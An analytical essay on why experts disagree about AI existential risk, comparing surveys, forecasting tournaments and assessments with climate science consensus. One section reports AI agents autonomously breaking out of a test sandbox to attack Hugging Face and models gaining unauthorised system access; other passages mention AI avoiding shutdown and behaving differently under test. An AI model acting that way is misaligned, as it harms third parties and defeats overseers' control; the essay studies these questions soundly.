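Coxon's central claim was about what his colleagues believe, and there is little evidence for it. Hubinger and Marks confirmed it, but nobody has published a survey of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. Coxon also said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. Both companies began with a mission to develop AI without catastrophe and attracted people who shared that aim, so some of the concern inside them existed before employees saw any confidential research.

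Coxon was more careful in interviews than in his posts. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that the pressure of a race forces companies to cut corners.

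### The sceptics' replies

A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop". Some people who had worked for the leading AI companies laughed at the claims, according to a BBC report relayed by the Albanian site Mesazhi. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated because he offered so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

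Fraser's objection works against anyone who calls the outcome inevitable. Hubinger and Hinton claim only that there is a substantial chance of it, which they can defend without showing that every advanced system would turn dangerous. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years and now runs an AI safety company, said the jokes were partly a reaction to hearing the same warning for many years. He still listed concrete risks that companies should prevent, such as hackers bypassing a model's safety restrictions.

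Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told the columnist Parmy Olson that he does not think an intelligence explosion is as real as Anthropic's staff believe, because many bottlenecks will take years to remove. In her column *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson repeats an old remark by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared fear of such an event to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But the companies do not reassure Olson, who asks why anyone would be safer if Anthropic reached self-improving AI before its competitors.

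The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman gives a more detailed reply in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He accepts that AI systems have improved parts of their own machinery. AlphaEvolve, for example, has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But he thinks nobody has shown that such improvements can sustain one another without people directing them. He compares this to biology, where chemists have spent seventy years learning to make components of living cells and still cannot assemble a working cell. He also argues that training needs a measurable objective, and that nobody could have written one for inventing calculus.

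Klainerman gives a good reason to doubt a runaway explosion, but loss of control may not require one. If people kept directing the research while AI did most of the work, progress could still be too fast for them to check, which is close to what Pachocki described. The comparison with biology is also imperfect, because AI researchers are improving systems that already work rather than building one from nothing. Klainerman accepts that many of the mathematical proofs OpenAI's systems have recently produced are correct, so he and the people he criticises disagree mainly about what those results imply.

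### What unfamiliarity explains

One explanation for the division is that sceptics do not know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this with a survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, who were about 10% of the 1,090 people emailed. Respondents rated their familiarity with technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

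Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. In the other cluster, people who believed that advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation tended to be concerned about catastrophe. Field measured correlations between answers and did not sort the respondents into two camps, so the study does not show how many experts hold each view.

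The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
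| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the group had only seven people. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the study, so they may not be typical.

The groups agreed most on the mildest statement, that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Overall, 77% agreed with it, while 43% agreed that the risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. Those answers are consistent if they think the danger is real but smaller than the loudest warnings claim.

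Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. For "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 58% had at most heard of the term. Respondents who were more familiar with these ideas tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

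Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them. His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety. And people can hold the idea without knowing its name, as 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive for self-preservation.

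Field also ran a small experiment within the survey, giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey. The texts took a few minutes to read, so the experiment is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds.

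The concerned respondents, in turn, were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. A sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that they worry because they know too little about how AI systems work.

### Eight weeks of structured debate

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer test of persuasion in April and May 2023. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were two specialists and nine "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The 11 concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Many members of this philosophical and charitable movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity.

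For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

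Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which is moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. They also agreed about much of the future. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

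The groups were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. Their median estimates were 40% and 30% for the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being. Much of the argument between them was therefore about whether the danger would come this century. The study also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This left out a world in which billions of people live on under the control of AI.

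The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event might lower the estimate to 6.2% if it happens and raise it to 29.7% if it does not. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25%, but the person now knows what evidence would be informative. One of the best cruxes for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap by only about a twentieth on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

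Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the rest to different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own peers would change their minds, so some of the division may last because people look first to colleagues who already agree with them.

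The study, later published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), was small, and its participants were chosen because they disagreed. Most of the sceptics were forecasters, so it is better evidence about why debate fails to persuade than about divisions among AI researchers. The sceptics did not think the danger trivial. Some considered a 1% risk high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die.

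### The security incidents of summer 2026

The sceptics in that study said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

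LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents had done exactly what people asked and the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed. He blames many AI companies' poor grasp of cybersecurity and thinks such incidents are wholly preventable. Coxon called the same events "warning shots" and hoped they would make American companies more willing to agree on a slower pace, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

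The two readings are partly compatible. LeCun may be right that the agents were pursuing their task, and better containment might have stopped them. But Coxon said the agents had hacked another company's systems of their own accord, and Forlini also describes the attack as autonomous. Researchers who worry about loss of control call this kind of behaviour misalignment.

An OpenAI safety researcher agrees with LeCun that AI companies understand cybersecurity poorly, but considers this one of the main reasons AI may do great harm. LeCun is reassured because the faults can be fixed, while the researcher is alarmed because companies have not fixed them. The incidents also do not settle the METR crux, since breaking into a platform does not show that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. They are strong evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of present systems, but much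 weaker evidence about whether a future system could escape permanently.

### The charge that sceptics are denialists

Some worried researchers compare their critics to people who deny climate change. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy titled a 2021 paper *AI Risk Denialism*. Field, who prefers the word "skepticism", warns that doubts about AI safety could be catastrophic and compares them to the doubts about climate science that delayed policy. The comparison implies that the sceptics are manufacturing doubt, or at least that their dissent meets Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions for harmful dissent.

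The condition of severe consequences is easily met, because wrongly dismissing a real risk of extinction would be the worst possible mistake. Some sceptics also have a commercial interest, since LeCun and Masad run AI companies and Fraser works for one. But Gebru, Bender, Narayanan and Kapoor are among the industry's best-known critics, so the charge of protecting producers does not fit them. The condition that the risks fall on different people is only partly met. A company's owners would keep most of the profit from taking a risk with AI, but would die with everyone else in an extinction.

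The charge that AI sceptics manufacture doubt fails mainly because putting the chance of an AI catastrophe near zero breaks no research standard. McKitrick's critics could point to an error in a calculation that used an accepted method, but there is no accepted method for estimating this risk. There is also no consensus to deny, since about half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey put the risk below 10%. LeCun's "zero concerns" is more confident than the evidence allows, but overconfidence is different from manufacturing doubt, and Yudkowsky and Soares can also be criticised for overconfidence. The charge would be more plausible against a company that tested its AI with methods it knew would miss dangerous behaviour and then published the results as proof of safety. That would resemble the industry studies of bisphenol A that used an insensitive strain of rat.

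### The charge that warnings are marketing

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions of the opposite charge. The first is that companies stress the danger of their products to make them seem powerful. The second is that they want to distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism. The third, and most popular, is that they want regulations that only a few large companies could meet, which economists call regulatory capture. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects all three.

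He argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, and cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose respondents were mostly academics. The survey shows that concern is common outside the companies, but it probably underrepresents their staff, so it cannot show that concern is equal inside them. He also notes that the executives now giving these warnings gave them before they had companies, and in some cases before there was an industry. If so, they did not invent the danger to sell AI, although they could still use it that way now.

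Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Giving up those shares is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence about the executives who stayed. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, so its leaders could gain or lose large sums depending on how investors see AI.

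LeCun's criticisms do not fit the marketing charge well. He calls the executives' talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and calls Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings. According to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026), LeCun worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction. That concern is harder to answer, because a company could sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that keep smaller rivals out.

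Biddle and Leuschner wrote their conditions for dissent that plays down a danger, so the conditions fit warnings poorly. A false alarm about AI could delay benefits the public would have gained from faster progress, and it might protect large companies from competition, but the companies would bear much of the cost of a real slowdown. The definition of manufactured doubt transfers better, because it depends on whether people spread a claim regardless of the evidence. The public statements by Coxon and his former colleagues do not seem to fit this definition. Coxon and Hubinger both volunteered that present models pose little or no risk of extinction, which marketers would have had reason to leave out. Capture is easier to judge from the rules a company proposes, particularly whether they would slow its own work as much as its competitors'.

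## Who counts as an expert

Agreement that humans are changing the climate rises with specialisation. In Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman's 2009 survey, 82% of the Earth scientists who replied saw a significant human contribution, as did 97% of the climate scientists who mostly published on climate change. According to Skeptical Science, the share was 77% among those who neither specialised in climate nor published research. A 2008 Gallup poll suggested that about 58% of the public would have agreed.

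This pattern, in which agreement rises with expertise, gives outsiders a reason to trust the specialists. If the evidence were weak, the people who work with it every day would be the most likely to notice, and agreement should fall as expertise increased.

The specialists have to work on the right question, though. Meteorologists study the atmosphere, but forecasting next week's weather does not require working out why the planet has warmed since the nineteenth century. Only 23 of the 36 meteorologists in the survey (64%) agreed. With so few people, the true share could be between about 48% and 79%, which is still well below the climate scientists' figure.

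Doran and Zimmerman could identify climate specialists from their field and publications, without knowing their opinions. These specialists also worked daily with the evidence for human-caused warming. It is much harder to find a comparable group for AI catastrophe.

### The same test for AI

The obvious specialists are the people who develop AI, but their views of the danger vary little with experience. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad long-run outcome, and Korzekwa and his co-authors found that seniority had little effect on the answers. If long experience of building AI revealed whether the danger was real, senior researchers should have answered differently from junior ones.

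In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in computational linguistics, the field closest to today's chatbots. They asked people who had published at the field's conferences whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who replied, from a target group of 6,323, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

The result looks more like the climate pattern if the speciality is AI safety, since the experts in Field's survey who were least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned. The pattern reverses if the speciality is prediction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, several groups estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear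 and biological risks, and 4.75% among 15 general experts on existential risk.

The groups were small, so these medians are imprecise. The 95% interval for the AI experts runs from 0.49% to 10% and overlaps with every other group's. The interval for the superforecasters, 0.10% to 0.75%, lies entirely below the intervals for the nuclear and biological experts and the general experts. The clearest gap is therefore between superforecasters and people who study catastrophes for a living, and expertise in AI seems to have mattered less. All of these answers predate GPT-4, so they are poor evidence of what the same people would say now.

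Figures are easily attributed to the wrong group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 Delphi study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), states that forecasters in the tournament estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction, but that figure was the AI experts' median, about eight times the superforecasters'.

Karnofsky argues in *AI Timelines* that no job or credential makes someone an expert on when AI will transform the world. The question draws on neuroscience (how AI models compare with brains), economics (whether growth could suddenly accelerate), the history of AI (whether past predictions were hype) and other subjects. He thinks the task is closer to predicting an election or trading in a market than to ordinary academic research. In his view, relying only on AI researchers would be like asking solar energy firms or oil companies to forecast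 climate change.

The comparison is fair about forecasting, because building a technology and predicting its effects require different skills. It is less fair about danger, because people who build AI systems see firsthand how those systems go wrong, and Karnofsky accepts that they understand part of the problem. He was also not a neutral judge, because he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which, to guide its own grants, had produced many of the reports he relied on.

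Forecasters with good records cannot replace a field of experts. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers are now known, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. Forecasters have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, more than a decade earlier than forecasters on the website Metaculus had predicted in 2021.

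### What each group was estimating

The tournament is unusual because its groups answered the same question. In most comparisons between groups of experts, the groups estimated different things, so their answers may differ because of the question as well as the people.

In February, the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers, and the median was 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. The lowest answer was the same as the median answer of AI researchers in 2023. But the question does not mention AI, so the estimates also cover nuclear war, pandemics and any other cause of these outcomes.

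Disempowerment also accounts for some of the 25%. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, though they thought this might not make the future bad. Another counted an outcome as disempowerment only if few or no human values survived.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel that, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progressed so quickly that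 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The same experts gave both estimates, so the fivefold difference in the median comes from the assumed speed of progress.

| Group | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | No deadline | Median 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
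| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25% |
| MIT's Delphi panel, 2026 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | By late 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 types of AI risk |

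The Delphi panel gave some of the highest figures over by far the shortest period because its threshold for catastrophe was so low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this, noting that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths had produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

Superforecasters are not always the least worried group. The institute's 2026 panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters' low estimates in the tournament therefore probably reflect doubts about extinction in particular, not a belief that AI is harmless.

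### How the Delphi study chose its experts

MIT's researchers defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge, professional experience or research contributions on the harms of AI. A person needed two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI research lab or a safety organisation, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. A professor of machine learning who had never worked on risk would not have qualified. Many of the academics in AI Impacts' surveys would probably not have met these criteria either, although the press could call both them and MIT's experts "AI experts".

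MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, mentions risk managers from banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors, and government policymakers. This is a sensible panel for comparing 24 kinds of harm, most of them unrelated to extinction, but a poor sample of people who know about AI.

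The researchers could trace 826 invitations, and 163 of the people invited (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panellists (40% of the panel) came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Nobody knows how many people saw these calls and ignored them, so the panel has no overall response rate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts.

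Panellists also chose which risks to rate, according to their own expertise, and between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The researchers suspected that this would raise the estimates further, because people may worry most about the subject they study. But specialists can evidently find a danger less alarming than their colleagues do. When each panellist picked three top concerns from the whole list, excessive reliance on AI came eighth, while it ranked only twentieth for severity in ratings by people who claimed expertise in it.

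### Who chooses to become a specialist

People who think AI could kill everyone have a much stronger reason to work on preventing it than people who find the idea absurd. AI safety would therefore contain many worried people even if nobody had learned anything by working in it.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 computer science graduates put the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% and the other 9,000 put it at 1%. If 40% of the first group and 2% of the second go into AI safety, the field gains 400 worried people and 180 less worried ones. Their median estimate is 20%, while the median among all the graduates is 1%. Someone comparing the medians might conclude that studying AI safety raises people's estimates twentyfold, although no one in this example has changed their mind.

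The real gap is smaller and takes less selection to explain. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 26% of researchers gave a probability of at least 25%. At least half of the summit attendees did. If researchers with such high estimates were about three times as likely as their colleagues to join the safety community and rise to its leadership, that would explain the whole gap. The calculation is rough because the two surveys asked different questions, but a threefold difference in career choice is easy to believe.

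Selection does not make the specialists wrong. Some may have changed careers because they studied the arguments and found them convincing, in which case the field has attracted people who understand the danger. A survey of current specialists cannot distinguish this from a field that attracts people who were already anxious. To tell the difference, researchers would have to question students before they chose a career and again some years later.

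Two findings suggest that exposure to the arguments does not explain all of the gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who had read a great deal about AI risk arrived at a Harvard talk with estimates similar to those of people who had read little. Whatever led them to attend seems to have mattered more than their reading. But only ten of the 89 people in the analysis called themselves experts, and Nate Soares, a co-author of the study, was the speaker.

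Selection probably affects AI researchers in the opposite direction. People who expect a technology to end in disaster may refuse to build it, and the Harvard study suggests that this could lower researchers' estimates of the risk. Opinions about the risk have therefore helped determine both who has the most technical knowledge and who has thought most about the danger.

Climate science must attract some people for the same reason, since a student who worries about the planet has more cause to study it. But the effect would have to be much larger to explain the specialists' agreement. For selection alone to raise agreement from 82% among all Earth scientists to 97% among climate specialists, scientists who accepted a human role in climate change would have to be about eight times as likely to become climate specialists as those who did not.

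Past polls also count against the idea that the field mainly attracted people who already believed in human-induced warming. If it had, its members should have stood out in Gallup's 1991 poll, but scientists doing research on global warming were hardly more likely than the other respondents to think that human-induced warming was under way. Agreement later rose among the specialists as the evidence accumulated, and then among other Earth scientists. By 2021 even most economic geologists agreed.

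A climate contrarian could still object that Doran and Zimmerman defined specialists by their peer-reviewed papers, so journals that rejected sceptical work would have kept sceptics out of the top group. This bias might have raised the 97% a little, but it cannot explain why most scientists in other branches of Earth science also agree, since their careers do not depend on climate journals. Climate scientists who enter the field with the wrong expectations can also check them against temperature records, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

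### Signatures without a denominator

Signed statements are the most extreme case of selection, because only people who agree with them sign. The Oregon Petition, which began circulating in 1998, urged the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Its organisers claim more than 31,000 signatures from Americans with science degrees.

The Oregon Petition against the Kyoto Protocol has about 31,000 signatures, roughly ten times the number of people who replied to Doran and Zimmerman's survey. But a degree in almost any science was enough to qualify, and millions of Americans have one. If ten million people could have signed, about 0.3% of them did. The rest may have disagreed, never seen the petition or thrown it away, so the list shows that some people with science degrees opposed the Protocol, but not how common that view was.

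The 2023 statement on extinction from AI has much better-known signatories, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It has the same flaw as a measure of opinion. Pollsters and researchers have since put its exact sentence, which calls for treating the risk as a global priority, to several groups they could count:

| Group | Number who answered | Share who agreed |
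|---|---|---|
| US voters, July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | 273 | about 40% |
| Audience at the Harvard event, before the talk, 2026 | 89 | 93% |

The three figures differ by more than 50 percentage points although the wording was identical. The dates explain some of this, because AI advanced considerably between 2023 and 2026, but not all of it, since the undergraduates agreed less than the voters who answered a year earlier. Any of the three groups could have supplied several dozen signatures for an open letter, and a reader would not have known whether a large majority or a minority of the group shared the signers' view.

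A list of names can refute the claim that no serious expert holds a view. The 2023 statement did this for AI, where many people had assumed that industry leaders were not worried. Its organisers could also have measured opinion by sending it to a defined group, such as everyone who had published at a major AI conference, and reporting how many declined to sign.

Journalists can misreport a list of researchers as a survey. William Anderegg's team sent out no questionnaire for its 2010 study of climate researchers, but Dacey (2010), in *Climate change sceptics are less ‘credible’ scientists, finds survey*, described participants who had answered a question and reported that 97% of them were convinced. That figure applied only to the most published researchers on the team's list.

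### 241 answers that may count as a few

A sample with a clear denominator and no obvious selection can still provide much less evidence than its size suggests. In Kauk's study of 241 language models, the mean estimate of the risk of human extinction or disempowerment was 10.2%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of that among the AI researchers who had answered the same question. If the models were independent judges, the usual formula would put the margin of error on the mean at about 0.6 points either way, but the risk is not known that precisely.

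The formula fails because it estimates the models' errors from the differences between their answers, and an error that all the models share does not show up in those differences. A standard correction treats the average of *n* judges whose errors have a correlation of *r* as about as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The 241 models would count as about ten judges with a correlation of 0.1, and as two with a correlation of 0.5. Nobody knows the true correlation, but models that learned from overlapping collections of text, including the same published polls, could easily have a high one.

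The models' answers also mostly agreed on the cause. Kauk gave the models four possible causes, and 88% of the answers chose loss of control over AI, 10% chose competition between developers, and almost none chose malicious use. He took the four options from one research paper on catastrophic AI risks, so the answers may reflect an argument that was already in the models' training data.

More expensive models in the study gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest, which is harder to explain as an echo of what people have written. Price is a rough indicator of ability, so this resembles the climate pattern, in which better-informed people agree more strongly. But expensive models may have absorbed more writing about AI risk, and Kauk treats the link only as an association. The time the models spent reasoning made almost no difference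 to their estimates. If they had been working the answer out from evidence, more reasoning should sometimes have changed it, so this result looks more like recall.

Human experts influence each other too. In the MIT study, the organisers showed panellists everyone's ratings and anonymous reasons after each round and let them revise their own. The Delphi method is designed to do this, and it removes disagreements that come from misunderstood definitions, but it also means the final ratings are not 272 independent judgements.

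A critic of the summit survey objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas, highlighted memos by prominent members of the group, polled the attendees, and presented the result as the view of leaders in AI safety. The complaint was mainly about the finding that 73% of respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, a danger several popular memos had stressed. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos and had thought about these questions long before.

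AI Impacts' survey respondents answer alone, which avoids both problems. But many of them must have seen the slogan that half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and a researcher with no firm view could easily settle on 10% too.

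## Which claims the experts in each field agree on

In both fields, experts agree most about what has already happened and least about how bad the future could be. Comparing the fields is easier with six separate questions: whether there is a trend, whether its cause is known, whether it has already done harm, how large its future effect will be, whether it could end in catastrophe, and what the remedy is.

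Few surveys cover all six, but formal assessments cover most of them. Because an assessment's writers have to agree on one text, the drafting rules affect how strongly it can state a claim.

### How the IPCC settles its wording

The IPCC reviews published studies and does no research of its own. For its Sixth Assessment Report, 234 authors wrote the volume on physical climate science, published in 2021. Experts and governments sent them more than 78,000 comments on the drafts.

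IPCC authors attach a level of confidence, from very low to very high, to each important finding. They base it on the evidence, which they rate as limited, medium or robust, and on the agreement, which they rate as low, medium or high. Findings with robust evidence and high agreement get the highest levels. A striking result that nobody has repeated gets a lower level, and so does a finding from many studies that contradict each other. Agreement refers to how consistent the studies and lines of evidence are, so it is more than a count of votes.

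A second scale defines words for probability. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The two scales measure different things, so a person can have very high confidence that a fair die is unlikely to show a six.

The authors also write a short summary for policymakers, which the IPCC's 195 member governments must approve line by line. Some authors attend the approval session and can refuse wording that the full report does not support. In Madrid in 1995, delegates and authors argued at length over which adjective to put before "human influence" and settled on "discernible". In 2014, governments removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary, but the graphs stayed in the full report. The approved summary therefore contains only what every government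 was willing to accept. This makes exaggeration less likely and makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later.

### How the AI assessments differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the second in a series that governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 people write it. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a group of senior advisers, an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

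The writers decide which comments to accept, and no government approves the text. The countries that nominated panel members include China and India but not the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

This procedure is much faster than the IPCC's. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and appeared two months later, while eight years separated the IPCC's last two volumes on physical science. But the procedure does not commit anyone to the text. According to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan were senior advisers and Sayash Kapoor was a writer, but readers cannot infer from this that any of them accepts a particular sentence. The writers also have no counterpart to the IPCC's scales. They often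 report that "some experts" believe one thing and "others" another, without estimating how many are on each side.

The United Nations set up its own scientific panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The panel's task is to record disagreements as well as consensus, but not to recommend policies, and it may not consider military uses. It published its first report, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, in July 2026. According to the disclaimer, the text represents a "broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page.

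The two AI assessments are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, two of the panel's members were senior advisers to the other report, and the panel cites that report for several of its own statements about deception and control.

### The trend, its cause and the harm so far

The least disputed claim in climate science is that the planet is warming. The corresponding claim for AI is that systems are rapidly becoming more capable, and the two assessments agree on that too. The United Nations panel notes that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

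The AI trend is harder to measure than the climate trend. A model may have seen the answers to a test during training, and tests soon become too easy to show which of two strong models is better. Some models can also tell a test from real use and may behave differently during the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which good results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be. Experts agree that capabilities are rising, but because of these problems they agree less on what the scores mean for practical work.

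Scientists took decades to establish the cause of global warming. In 1995 the IPCC reported a "discernible" human influence on the climate. Its next three reports concluded that humans had "likely", then "very likely", then "extremely likely" caused most of the recent warming. The 2021 report states that it is "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land". It gives a best estimate of 1.07 °C of human-caused warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s (likely range 0.8 to 1.3 °C), which is practically all of the warming observed. Counts of papers and surveys of climate specialists have also found around 97% agreement that humans are causing global warming.

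Experts agree that people are causing AI progress by spending more on computing power and finding better training methods. But developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does or predict how it will fail, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Yann LeCun and Jacob Coxon drew opposite lessons from the same runaway agents this summer. Their disagreement was partly about what caused the agents' behaviour, which nobody fully understands.

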